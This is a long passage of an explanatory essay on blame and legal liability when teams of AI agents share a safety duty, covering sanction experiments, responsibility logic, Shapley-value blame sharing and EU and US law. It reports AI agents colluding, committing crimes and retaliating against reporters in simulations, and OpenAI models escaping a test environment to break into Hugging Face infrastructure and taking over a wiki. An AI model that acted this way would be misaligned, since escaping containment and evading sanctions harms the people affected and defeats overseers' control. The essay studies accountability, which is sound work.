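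With 90 runs in each condition, severe collusion occurred in 50 per cent of runs without rules, 44.4 per cent with the written ban, and 5.6 per cent with the governance graph. Collusion fell with all six combinations of models. Listing the sanctions was not enough to make the agents comply, and the controller issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the fines, because agents under the graph also received a notice every round with their current status and advice on how to recover, while the written ban never changed. A condition with notices but no fines would help separate their effects.

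In the simulated town, Hyland-Wood and colleagues found almost the opposite. This table gives the total number of crimes in five runs of each condition:

| Condition | All crimes | Crimes by the other nine agents |
|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 191 | 39 |
| Sanctions, with uncertain proof | 267 | 18 |
| Sanctions, with proof from signed records | 260 | 9 |
| Crimes blocked | 0 | 0 |

The second column leaves out an agent called Anchor, which committed most of the crimes. Its profile included the instruction to "manufacture productive conflict". The other nine agents committed fewer crimes with sanctions, although five runs per condition are too few to be sure of this. Anchor kept committing crimes despite the sanctions. When a later study made reporting easier, the median time between a sanction and the same agent's next crime was one simulated hour, or a single turn. Sanctioned agents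 also targeted the agents that had reported them.

These crimes are acts by individuals, so the experiment is relevant to shared duties only for what it shows about penalties and blocking. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) supports a similar conclusion. Hyland-Wood and colleagues report that in their market of 18 agents, a mediator that guaranteed both sides of each trade did better than costly sanctions or a court.

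Public-goods games come closer to a shared duty. Each player decides how much money to put into a common pool, which grows and is then divided equally. The group does best if everyone contributes, but each player does best by keeping its own money. Groups of people usually contribute more once they can pay to punish those who hold back. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, a 2026 comparison of such games, the option to punish lowered contributions in four of the nine models for which the comparison was possible. Contributions fell most in the models that punished most. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports that punishment raised people's final contributions by about 12 tokens, while the agents' contributions fell by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens.

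### Whether a penalty means anything to an agent

A language-model agent encounters a fine as a number in its prompt. The firms in the market experiment were told to maximise profit, and they read about the fine, which reduced their profit, before their next decision. Anchor was told to seek conflict, and in its written reasoning it treated a report against it as more conflict rather than as a loss. The most likely explanation for the different results is that a penalty works when it counts against the agent's goal and the agent knows about it when it next acts. Nobody has tested this by changing the goal while keeping the sanction the same, and the public-goods results suggest that a visible loss is not always enough.

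Reid and colleagues are right that dismissal and liability do not deter an agent, but fines apparently can in some settings. Fines can work whether or not the agent minds them, but the agent has to remember them. An agent that starts each night with an empty memory cannot learn from last night's penalty unless the operator puts it in the prompt or uses it in training. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) makes a similar division, treating a sanction as a lower reward for algorithms that learn from rewards, but more often as a restriction for language-model agents, such as rejecting an output, making the agent try again under tighter rules, or temporarily excluding it.

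Restrictions do not depend on the agent's goals. If the operator revokes B's access to the restart command, B loses that access whether or not it cares. But the operator has to make sure the same model doesn't regain access under another name.

Penalties for a whole group are the hardest to justify for AI teams. Among people, they can work because members who expect to share the penalty watch one another. None of these experiments penalised a whole team for one member's act, and what happened in the town gives little reason to expect that doing so would work. When the host cheated, the other organisations' agents kept filing reports that had no effect, and none of them proposed removing an agent of the cheating organisation, although the rules allowed it. A fine on the company that deployed the agents avoids these difficulties, because the company has money to lose and can redesign the team.

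### Proposals for larger systems

Some researchers want to build checks like these into whole populations of agents. Hu and colleagues (2025) argue against relying on the good behaviour of each agent and call for "systemic responsibility", meaning that a system should stay in agreement with human values throughout its life and that people should be able to measure, verify and trace whether it does. AI moderators would handle routine operation and leave ethical dilemmas and exceptional cases to people. Their position paper argues for this design but does not test it. They also reviewed ten kinds of multi-agent application, from software development to financial trading, and found none with safeguards against hostile behaviour.

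*Distributional AGI Safety*, by Tomašev and colleagues (2025), is about markets in which agents trade with one another. As Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues summarise it, such markets need incentives that reward good behaviour, permanent identities that agents cannot forge, tamper-resistant records of what each agent did, and contracts that software can check. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms* adds a trust score for each agent, based on its past compliance. Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, in *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, support reputation systems but warn that participants can manipulate them or create many false identities.

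Researchers have tested only parts of this. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested published sanctions and a permanent log in a market of two firms, and Hyland-Wood and colleagues tested signed records in a town of ten agents. Neither experiment included trust scores or agents that could return under a new identity. Trust scores would also have to measure more than individual compliance. After the 02:00 outage, A and B would both still have perfect scores, since each had checked the other server before restarting.

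## Who is to blame when a shared duty is breached

In the 02:00 outage, each agent followed its own rule, yet each could have prevented the outage by waiting. Logicians who study blame usually begin with the second fact, on the principle that people are morally responsible for what they did only if they could have done otherwise. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt discussed this principle in 1969. Mohsen and Naumov (2026) point out in *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* that Frankfurt himself constructed cases in which it fails, but it remains the most common starting point.

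An agent is usually defined as *counterfactually responsible* for an outcome if, at some point, it had a strategy that would have prevented the outcome whatever the others did. It need not have had this strategy at the start, since it may gain one once others have moved. Intentions and rules are irrelevant under this definition, so an agent can be responsible without having meant any harm, and an agent that behaved badly is not responsible if nothing it could have done was certain to prevent the outcome.

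### Gaps and diffusion

*Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) illustrates the test with the rule for launching American Minuteman II nuclear missiles. The President decides whether to order a launch. Two officers must then turn their keys at the same time, and the keys are 12 feet apart so that nobody can turn both. If the missiles launch, all three are responsible, because the President could have prevented it by withholding the order and either officer could have prevented it by not turning a key.

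Suppose the country is under attack and the missiles ought to launch but don't. A President who gave no order is still not responsible, because an order would not have guaranteed a launch. If the President gave the order and one officer refused, that officer is not responsible either, since the other might have refused too.

No single agent is responsible for the failure to launch, so it is a *responsibility gap*. Two or more agents are each responsible for the launch, which logicians call *diffusion of responsibility*. The experiments with safety leads use that term in a different sense.

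In *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (2025), Naumov and Tao give a second example of diffusion, in which Congress passes a bill, the President vetoes it, and Congress fails to override the veto. The President could have signed the bill and Congress could have overridden the veto, so both are responsible for the bill's failure. They consider diffusion generally undesirable because it invites a "circle of blame", in which each party blames the other.

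### Avoiding gaps

Naumov and Tao's result about gaps applies to decisions with two possible outcomes, Yes and No, in which everyone knows all earlier moves. They call an agent a "dictator" at a given point if, from there, it can guarantee whichever outcome it chooses. A mechanism is an "elected dictatorship" if every possible course of events reaches a point where some agent, not necessarily the same one each time, is a dictator. Naumov and Tao prove that a mechanism has no gaps if and only if it is an elected dictatorship.

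A mechanism with a dictator has no gap, because the dictator could have prevented whatever happened. Conversely, take a mechanism without gaps and follow any course of events to the first point where some agent can guarantee an outcome. Suppose that agent A can guarantee Yes there, but not No. Events can then continue so that A keeps its power to guarantee Yes, never gains the power to guarantee No, and the outcome is Yes. Nobody could guarantee anything before that point, and nobody else can guarantee No while A can guarantee Yes. So nobody is responsible for the Yes, which contradicts the assumption that the mechanism has no gaps. A must therefore have been able to guarantee No as well, which makes A a dictator.

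A dean may be able to settle a question personally or pass it to a committee of three that votes by paper ballot. If the dean passes it on, no committee member can guarantee a result, but the dean is responsible for whatever the committee decides because the dean could have settled the question alone. An operator who could set the restart times but leaves them to agents A and B is in much the same position. A gap in responsibility among the agents may therefore disappear once the analysis includes the people who deployed them.

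The theorem requires somebody to be responsible for good outcomes as well as bad ones. A safety duty only requires somebody to be responsible for breaches, which is much easier to arrange. Under "not both", either server agent could have prevented an outage, so a breach leaves no responsibility gap. Yet neither agent is a dictator, because neither can cause an outage alone. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, count only breaches and find many mechanisms with neither gaps nor diffusion.

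The theorem also fails if there are three possible outcomes, because an agent may then be able to prevent each of them without being able to guarantee any.

### Avoiding diffusion

Responsibility is diffused when more than one agent is responsible for an outcome. Naumov and Tao prove that if agents move one at a time and see every earlier move, a mechanism that never diffuses responsibility must again be an elected dictatorship.

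To see why, suppose one agent chooses between two branches, a different agent makes the final choice on the first branch, and a result *Y* is possible only on that branch. If *Y* happens, both agents are responsible, because the first could have taken the other branch and the last could have chosen something else. The only way to avoid shared responsibility is for every final choice to include all the possible results, which makes whoever takes it a dictator. The full proof first shrinks the tree of possible moves to the smallest equivalent one, so that redundant moves don't hide this pattern.

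With only two agents, one must be a dictator from the start, because the two are in effect racing to be the first to hold the whole decision, and one side always has a winning strategy in a finite race of this kind. With three agents, there may be no dictator at the start. For example, a scheduling agent could choose whether A or B moves last under "exactly one", and whichever moves last would decide the outcome.

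The converse is false. In the veto example, Congress can guarantee either result from the start, since it can reject the bill or override a veto, yet diffusion still occurs.

This second theorem does not hold when agents choose simultaneously. A majority vote by paper ballot has neither diffusion nor a dictator, but with three or more voters this is because nobody is responsible for anything.

### The two servers

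The table applies the counterfactual test to A and B.

| Duty | Breach | Responsible if both choose at once | Responsible if B sees A's move first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not both | Both restart | A and B | A and B |
| At least one | Both wait | A and B | A and B |
| Exactly one | Both restart or both wait | Nobody | B |

If the agents choose at the same time, then on the answerability reading no agent is bound by "exactly one", but at least one agent is bound by each of the other two duties. Letting B see A's move closes the gap, because B can always do the opposite of A. The diffusion in the other two rows remains because, as Jiang and Naumov observe, an agent that could prevent the breach without seeing anyone's move can still do so when the agents take turns.

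Even when agents decide in turn, there can be outcomes for which no one is responsible. In many US states, a prisoner on death row receives clemency only if a state board and the governor both support it, and the board decides first. If the board refuses, neither is responsible for the execution, because the board could not have guaranteed the governor's support and the governor could not overrule the board. An AI team has the same problem if two agents must both approve an urgent fix.

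Another test of responsibility picks out the agent that removed the last chance of a good outcome, which in the clemency case is the board. Under a best-effort test, an agent is responsible if it didn't make its best effort. Mohsen and Naumov describe three people who vote by paper ballot on whether to spare a cat and all vote to kill it. None could have saved it alone, but each is responsible on this test because a vote to spare it could only have helped. The best-effort test doesn't close the gap when A and B choose at the same time under "exactly one", because neither restarting nor waiting dominates the other.

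The gap under "exactly one" also depends on how the operator describes the harm. If both servers restart and the operator asks only who is responsible for the outage, both agents are, since each could have prevented it by waiting. But waiting would have risked leaving the security fix uninstalled. Mohsen and Naumov face the same choice in an example where factories must each dump waste into one of two lakes, and a factory can spare one lake only by endangering another. They count dead fish in any lake as the harm. Counting either failure as the harm seems right for a duty with two parts, because otherwise A could be responsible whatever it does, for an outage if it restarts or for a missing fix if it waits.

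Blame also depends on what the agents know. In Naumov and Tao's paper on gaps, Alice hides a short straw and a long one in her hand, and Bob draws the wrong one. It would be odd to blame him for not drawing the other, because he had no way of knowing which was which. Naumov and Tao therefore count an agent as responsible only if it knew how to prevent the outcome. If B moves second but the message about A's move gets lost, B, like Bob, doesn't know which choice would work, and the gap under "exactly one" returns.

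With imperfect information, the theorem about gaps splits into two weaker statements. A mechanism has no gaps if, on every course of events, some agent at some point knows how to guarantee Yes and how to guarantee No. Every mechanism without gaps meets a weaker condition, that on every course of events some agent at some point knows how to guarantee one outcome and can guarantee the other, even if it doesn't know how. Some mechanisms meet only the weaker condition, and neither condition describes the gap-free mechanisms exactly.

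The test does not account for plans. At least in my reading of the server cases, this is a more serious weakness, and it would be easy to miss in the table.

Suppose the plan is for A to restart and B to wait, but B restarts too. Under "not both", both agents are responsible, including A, which followed the plan. Neither is responsible under "exactly one", even though B broke the plan. An investigator with a closed plan can instead ask which agent departed from it, which in both cases is B.

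### Responsibility for the gap itself

When nobody is responsible for a breach, somebody may still be responsible for the fact that nobody is. In their paper on higher-order responsibility, Jiang and Naumov call an agent second-order responsible if nobody is responsible for the breach in the ordinary way and the agent could have ensured that somebody was. In the clemency case, the board is second-order responsible because supporting the petition would have left the governor solely responsible for any execution.

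Sometimes nobody is responsible at the second level either, and then one can ask about the third. Jiang and Naumov prove that when *n* agents each move once, in turn, somebody is always responsible at some level up to the *n*th. Their example is a conference paper that nobody reviews. If the organisers assigned a reviewer, the reviewer is responsible; otherwise, the committee's chair is second-order responsible.

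Shi (2023) remarks in *Responsibility in Extensive Form Games* that an ordinary responsibility gap often shows that managers did not assign tasks in an accountable way. An operator makes this mistake by having A and B choose at the same time under an "exactly one" duty, and can correct it by letting one agent see the other's move before choosing.

Checking a large team for responsibility gaps or diffusion is difficult. Jiang and Naumov study agents that each act once, in a fixed order, under a duty written as a logical formula. Even in this simple setting, either check is at least as hard as the hardest problems in NP, so a fast method that works for every team is unlikely. A computer can easily try all 1,024 combinations of choices for ten agents with two options each, but it cannot try them all for a hundred agents.

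### Diffusion as a safety net

Mohsen and Naumov treat diffusion of responsibility as a goal. A mechanism has "peer *k*-oversight" if every harmful outcome has at least *k* agents responsible for it. Each of them had a sure way to prevent the harm, so it happens only if they all fail to use it.

In the main example, six factories take turns to dump waste into three lakes. Four factories border each lake, and its fish die only if all four dump waste there. One AI agent controls the first three factories and another controls the last three. Either agent can save all the fish, even if the other is faulty or hostile, by sending its three loads to three different lakes. The other agent can then add at most two loads to any lake, so no lake receives more than three.

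Mohsen and Naumov prove that if any reassignment of the decisions achieves *k*-oversight, then one with only *k* agents does. They also give an algorithm that finds such an assignment or shows that none exists. Its running time is polynomial in the size of the graph of possible moves, but that graph can be enormous for a large team.

For a safety duty, this seems a better aim than having exactly one responsible agent. When B moves last under "exactly one", it is clear whom to blame, but one mistake by B is enough for a breach, whereas an outage under "not both" takes two mistakes. But under "not both", each agent may rely on the other to be careful.

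### Blaming the group first

The counterfactual test gives only a yes or a no, and it requires certainty. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, instead measure blame on a scale from 0 to 1. An agent's blame for an outcome, compared with a particular alternative, is

δ × (*N* − *c*)/*N*.

Here δ is how much less likely the outcome would have been under the alternative, and *c* is the alternative's extra cost, or 0 if it costs no more. *N* is a number larger than any of the costs, and a larger *N* makes cost matter less. The agent's overall blame is the highest value across all the alternatives.

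The probabilities can be the ones the agent should have had, rather than its own. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would use these to judge a doctor who never read the warnings about a drug, even if the doctor honestly thought it was safe. The same would apply to an agent that never read the maintenance calendar.

This measure gives the wrong result for groups. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) describes 100 fishermen on a lake whose fish will die out if at least ten of them overfish. Each correctly expects at least ten others to overfish, so each thinks holding back would make almost no difference. Every fisherman's blame is then close to 0, although the group is clearly to blame.

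Friedenberg and Halpern solve this by calculating the group's blame first. They use the same formula, but δ is now how much the group could have lowered the probability of the outcome by coordinating, and the cost includes the cost of coordinating. The group's blame is high if the fishermen could easily have agreed on fines for overfishing, and low if no two of them speak the same language.

This measure gives an answer where the counterfactual test leaves a gap. Suppose A and B choose at the same time under "exactly one", and a reasonable observer would have given each a 50 per cent chance of restarting. The chance of a breach is then one half, and neither agent can change it alone. If the two could have agreed on a plan at no cost, they could have reduced that chance to zero, so the pair's blame is ½. It is not 1, even if a breach occurs, because the measure depends on how likely a breach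 was beforehand. If they had no way to communicate, the pair's blame is 0, and the next question is who left them that way.

### Dividing the group's blame

Friedenberg and Halpern then divide the group's blame among its members, subject to three conditions. The shares must add up to the group's blame. Renaming the agents must not change their shares. And if an agent adds at least as much to every possible group's blame in one situation as in another, its share must be at least as large in the first. Only the Shapley value, which comes from the theory of sharing gains from cooperation, meets all three conditions.

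If the agents join the group one at a time, each adds some amount to the group's blame. An agent's Shapley value is the average of what it adds over all possible joining orders.

For example, suppose a faulty update will certainly do harm unless somebody cancels it. Agent A can cancel it alone, while B and C can do so only by both confirming. Cancelling costs nothing, but nobody does it. Any group that contains A, or both B and C, could have prevented the harm and has blame 1. Every other group has blame 0. In each order, one agent turns a group that could not have prevented the harm into one that could:

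| Order of joining | Agent that makes the difference |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | A |
| A, C, B | A |
| B, A, C | A |
| C, A, B | A |
| B, C, A | C |
| C, B, A | B |

A makes the difference in four of the six orders, so its share is 2/3. B and C get 1/6 each. If all three choose at the same time, only A is responsible under the counterfactual test, even though B and C together could have stopped the update just as A could. In the earlier "exactly one" case, A and B split the pair's blame of 1/2 equally, so each gets 1/4.

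An agent can share the blame even if it did its own part. Friedenberg and Halpern give the example of a seven-member committee that fails to pass a bill needing four votes. Members could have pressured one another, at a cost. One member who voted no has a degree of blame of about 0.073. Another with the same beliefs, who could have changed her vote at a quarter of the cost, has 0.120. A member who voted yes still has 0.022, because she could have pressured the others more.

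Some philosophers doubt that a group's blame can always be divided among its members. Friedenberg and Halpern cite David Cooper, who in 1968 compared collective responsibility to the flavour of a stew, which comes from how the ingredients combine and not from a fixed amount contributed by each. Cooper would presumably reject the condition that individual shares of blame add up to the group's total. His point fits the two sepsis modules that used different temperature scales. If either coder could have changed its module equally easily, the Shapley value gives each coder half the blame, but only because the case is symmetric, not because either module was faulty.

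The calculation also needs more information than the counterfactual test does: probabilities, costs, and an estimate of what every possible subgroup could have achieved. *Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps* (2026) measures how far a group of agents reduces the actions open to another agent. It notes that computing Shapley values for *k* agents requires 2ᵏ counterfactual scenarios, which is more than a billion for 30 agents.

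Before deployment, a designer can use the counterfactual test to find breaches that no single agent could have been certain of preventing, and then change who decides what, and in what order. The Shapley value is more useful after a breach, for dividing a cost among several parties that could each have done more. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) combines the two, using a counterfactual test to decide whether an agent is responsible and the Shapley value to decide how much. In one of its examples, an agent with an 80 per cent chance of stopping the outcome bears more responsibility than one with a 40 per cent chance.

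### Whether a share of the blame is reason enough to act

Dividing blame may leave every agent with too little reason to prevent the harm. Suppose any one of ten agents could prevent a $1,000 loss by spending $200, and the operator uses the Shapley value to divide the loss among them as fines. Each agent would pay $100 if the loss happened, so an agent that minimises its own costs would do nothing, even though spending $200 would save $1,000. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2021) likewise finds that the Shapley value is not "performance-incentivizing", and that a common alternative, the Banzhaf index, may blame agents too much.

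The operator could instead fine every responsible agent the full $1,000, which is closer to the counterfactual test. This gives each agent a strong reason to act if it thinks nobody else will, but each would still prefer that another agent act instead. The table shows the chance that nobody acts when the agents choose simultaneously and without a plan. They all act with the same probability, set so that no agent could do better by changing its own.

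| Number of agents | Loss divided equally | Full fine for each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 16% | 4% |
| 4 | 74% | 12% |
| 10 | 100% | 17% |

Full fines work much better than divided ones, but adding agents still makes the loss more likely. These figures are based on the assumption that agents treat a fine as a cost, which language-model agents do only in some settings.

Under full fines, having the agents take turns removes the remaining risk. If each agent can see whether an earlier one has acted, and none has, the last agent will pay $200 to act rather than $1,000 for the loss. If the loss is divided among ten agents, the last agent will pay its $100 share rather than $200 to act, so the loss still happens.

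## Where the law puts the duty

Nobody can sue A or B over the 02:00 outage, because courts can order damages only from legal persons, meaning human beings and organisations such as companies. In 2017 a committee of the European Parliament suggested that robots might one day become legal persons, but the idea never reached the European Commission's agenda (Custers, Lahmann and Scott, 2025, *From liability gaps to liability overlaps*). A court therefore looks for a person or company behind an AI team and doesn't have to decide whether the team is a moral agent.

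In June 2026, a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries. According to *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026), the court rejected the defence that users can check the answers themselves, and treated the summaries as an expression of Google's own business.

### How a company comes to owe the duty

*Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) describes the main routes to liability in US law. If a court treats an agent as a product, the manufacturer is usually strictly liable for defects, meaning it is liable however careful it was. If the court treats the agent as a service, the claimant normally has to show negligence, meaning a lack of reasonable care. A company that uses agents can be negligent in selecting or supervising them. It may also be vicariously liable, as an employer is for wrongs its employees commit at work.

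Vicarious liability fits shared duties poorly because it requires a wrong by a subordinate, and in the 02:00 outage neither agent broke its rule. Negligence fits better because a careful operator would have noticed that the rule itself was faulty, so the operator may have breached its own duty of care.

The care a court expects depends on the risk. Gabison and Xian think an agent that designs a public library and orders the materials needs closer supervision than one that books a holiday. If a system is too opaque for anyone to show what went wrong, a court may infer carelessness from the harm itself.

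### One claimant and three companies

When several companies are liable for the same harm, a court may hold them jointly and severally liable. Each then owes the claimant the full amount, though the claimant cannot collect more than that in total. A company that has paid more than its share can claim contributions from the others.

Suppose an outage costs a customer $100,000. A court finds the operator 20 per cent at fault, A's developer 50 per cent and B's developer 30 per cent, but A's developer is bankrupt and pays nothing.

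| Rule | Customer receives | Operator finally pays | B's developer finally pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each company owes only its own share | $50,000 | $20,000 | $30,000 |
| Joint and several, and whoever paid the customer bears the shortfall | $100,000 | $70,000 | $30,000 |
| Joint and several, and the solvent companies share the shortfall | $100,000 | $40,000 | $60,000 |

In the last two rows, the customer can sue the operator alone and recover everything, even though the operator was the least at fault. Legal systems differ on who then bears the bankrupt company's share, and some restrict the rule. California keeps it for economic losses such as medical bills, but each defendant pays only its own share of compensation for pain and suffering.

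Gabison and Xian expect courts to favour joint and several liability for harms caused by teams of agents, because working out each provider's contribution is complicated. This rule does more to compensate victims than to prevent harm. If strictly liable companies later split the damages equally, doing nothing to prevent the harm can still be cheaper for each of them, as it is for agents that share a fine. A company has a stronger reason to act if it expects to be the only one able to pay.

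### Agents that no person chose

Joint and several liability helps a claimant only after they have shown that each defendant is liable. This is difficult when agents from different companies are first connected while the software is running. In a June 2026 piece for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, Anita Srinivasan describes an agent built by company X that hands part of a job to an agent from company Y, which then calls one from company Z, without any person choosing that combination.

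When a product has a long supply chain, product law usually makes one company liable for the whole product. In an example from Custers and colleagues, an airline with a faulty engine can hold the aircraft's manufacturer liable without finding out who made the engine, and the manufacturer can then claim against its supplier. But the manufacturer chose that engine, while Company X never specified Y's or Z's agent. A court would therefore have to decide whether X "assembled" a product that its software put together on its own.

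Liability modelled on employment has a similar problem, because it requires someone who authorised the agent's actions. The company that deployed X's agent may not know that Z's agent worked on its behalf. A task can also involve far more than three agents. Farrar (2026), in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, quotes Jordi Weinstock of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center on agents that split tasks among thousands of sub-agents, so that no human can easily reconstruct who did what.

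Anita Srinivasan thinks the central problem is missing records. Without a log of each handoff, a claimant will struggle to show which agent caused the harm, and a court has no evidence for dividing the fault. Joint and several liability solves only the problem of dividing the fault. If X, Y and Z all wrongfully contributed, the customer can recover in full without knowing their shares. But if nobody can show that Z's agent contributed at all, the customer has no claim against Z.

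### What the official texts cover

The European Union's AI Act distinguishes between providers and deployers. A provider develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, while a deployer uses it. Article 25, on supply chains, and Article 73, on incident reports, bear on shared duties. The table compares them with the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, California's AB 316, and Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI.

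| Text | Whom it binds | Status in early December 2026 | Does it address several agents acting together? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 25 | Providers of high-risk systems and their suppliers | Postponed to December 2027 or to 2028 | Indirectly, through agreements with suppliers |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, and sometimes deployers | Practical effect unclear until the high-risk rules start | Not expressly |
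| Product Liability Directive | Manufacturers, including makers of software and components | Covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026 | Partly, through rules on connected products |
| AB 316 | Defendants who developed, modified or used the AI | In force since 1 January 2026 | No |
| Singapore's framework | Nobody, because it is voluntary guidance | Published in January 2026 | Yes, but only as advice |

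An amending law called the AI Omnibus changed the AI Act's dates when it came into force in July 2026. Most duties for stand-alone high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027, the law firm White & Case reports in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The Slovenian regulator AKOS says the high-risk rules as a whole start in 2027 or 2028.

Under the European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 25*, a company takes on the provider's duties if it changes the purpose of a general-purpose system so that the system becomes high-risk. A hospital that turned an office assistant into a triage tool could therefore become its provider. The provider of a high-risk system must also have a written agreement with whoever supplies its models, tools or components, covering the information and technical access the provider needs. It can hardly sign such an agreement with a supplier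 that its agent finds at run time. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt from this requirement, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, comes closest to dealing with a joint harm. It treats software as a product, and courts deciding whether a product is defective must consider the foreseeable effects of other products used with it. If two companies are liable for the same damage, the claimant can hold them jointly and severally liable. A manufacturer is also liable for connected components if it authorised or consented to the connection. Company X arguably did so when it built an agent that picks its own partners, but courts have yet to settle this. Individuals can claim compensation under the directive for injury, damage to property and loss of data, so a patient whose sepsis the classifier missed might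 have a claim. The directive does not cover lost business income, such as the sales a shop lost in the server outage.

AB 316 prevents defendants from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Anita Srinivasan objects that it does not specify which company loses this defence when three companies' agents interact, but on its face the ban applies to all three, since each developed or used an AI system involved in the harm. AB 316 does lack a rule for dividing the loss, and it still allows each company to present evidence that another was at fault.

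The US may have to rely largely on lawsuits to keep AI agents safe. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House prefers lawsuits to new rules for keeping AI safe, but that experts doubt whether existing law covers agents that go rogue. Congress is drafting bills. *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (Weil, 2026) calls for three legal changes to make AI companies answer for what their systems do. In December, *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) also found fundamental gaps in liability, especially for the developers of AI models.

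### Incident reports written for one system

The European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 73* requires the provider of a high-risk system to report a serious incident once the provider has established a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between "the AI system" and the incident. The deadline is 15 days after the provider becomes aware of the incident, 10 days if somebody died, and two days for widespread infringements of people's rights or serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

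The Commission explained these terms in its *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) and does not appear to have published a final version. In *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (2026), Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz argue that the draft assumes a single system and a single event. They cite German fuel prices, which rose when pricing algorithms reacted to one another without explicit coordination. They also cite a cyberattack whose organisers split it into tasks that each looked innocent to the AI agent carrying them out.

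The criticism holds for some joint harms but not all. Under the draft, an incident or malfunction counts as a cause if the harm would not have happened without it. Each of the two restarts in the 02:00 outage meets this test. With a dozen pricing algorithms, prices might still have risen if any single one had behaved differently, so perhaps none of them meets it.

What counts as "the AI system" also matters. If one provider sells A and B as a single product, their double restart is unexpected behaviour by that product, and the draft lists unexpected behaviour as an example of an incident or malfunction. If two providers sell them separately, each can say that its own agent worked as intended. Fernández Ashman and colleagues want the guidance to recognise that unexpected behaviour can also come from interaction between systems. One of the draft's footnotes already quotes a broader definition,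 from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), that covers a "series of events" and "one or more AI systems".

This change would still leave out many shared safety duties. A sepsis classifier would normally be a medical device, and Article 73 requires reports about medical devices only for breaches of fundamental-rights law. A missed sepsis case would instead fall under the medical device rules. The draft limits reporting in the same way for critical infrastructure, where other EU laws already require reports.

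Deployers also have a duty to inform the provider of a serious incident, and the draft gives them 24 hours to do so. If they cannot reach the provider, they take on its reporting duties. A deployer that does not know whose agents worked for it would not know whom to inform.

Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models report under a different article, which two incidents involving OpenAI have already tested. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Herbosch and Bastians (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. In September, the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report about a German wiki that its agents had taken over. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report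 It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that the law required this report, since nobody had died and critical infrastructure had kept running.

### Overlapping duties and partial liability

Anita Srinivasan proposes compulsory logs of handoffs and a verifiable identity linking each agent to its developer. Legislators would also choose a rule for dividing liability when agents from several companies combine without a person's approval. One option is to presume that the coordinating agent's developer is primarily responsible unless it can show otherwise. This would give the claimant an obvious company to sue. However, Gabison and Xian warn that if only that developer is liable, the makers of the other agents have no incentive to improve them. The developer could recover part of the cost from those makers by contract, but only if the companies had agreed on terms beforehand.

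Custers and colleagues would spread the duty more widely. They argue that designing, deploying and using complex technology overlap, so the companies involved should have overlapping duties of care. Each company would be liable unless it proved that it had no control at all, and those found liable would pay in proportion to their control or influence. A company could also have a duty to report a danger without a duty to fix it. Under such a duty, if B's developer noticed the flaw in the restart rule, it would have to warn the operator, even if only the operator could change the rule.

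Proportional liability is closer to a shared safety duty than joint and several liability is, because no company has to answer for the whole harm just because it was involved. But the customer again loses $50,000 when one company goes bankrupt, as in the first row of the table. The customer might also have to sue every company separately, and Custers and colleagues accept that court procedure would have to change to keep this affordable. Joint and several liability can divide the loss among solvent companies in similar proportions if they can claim contributions from each other, and it leaves the risk of bankruptcy with the defendants.

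The EU considered a milder way to help claimants. The proposed AI Liability Directive would have let courts presume a causal link in some cases unless the defendant disproved it. Custers and colleagues cite it as a step in their direction, but the Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

Weinstock and two Harvard colleagues, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain, start from ownership instead. As Farrar describes it, their scheme sorts AI systems by how dangerous they are and whether anyone can answer for them, much as medieval English law distinguished owned dogs from foxes and wolves. The owner of a dangerous system would answer for it, as the owner of a dangerous dog does. A dangerous system with no accountable owner would be a "wolf". The scheme works well for A and B if one company runs both. It is less clear how it would apply to a swarm in which every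 agent has an owner but the harm comes from how the agents interact.

### Chilling effects and the nearest employee

Wider liability could discourage useful work. Custers and colleagues warn that companies may avoid cooperating on new technology if they can't tell what they might have to pay for, and that less cooperation could make products less safe. Companies might also choose not to learn how their systems behave so that they can more easily deny having had any control. Compulsory logs would make that harder. Insurance may not remove the uncertainty about liability, since Fernández Ashman and colleagues report that several large insurers want to exclude systemic AI risks from their cover.

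Another objection is that people may blame whoever was closest to the machine. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. In the server case, this could be the engineer on call at 02:00, who had approved the maintenance window but could not see the agents' checks or stop their restarts in time. The customer would normally sue the company, which could still discipline the engineer and leave the faulty rule in place.

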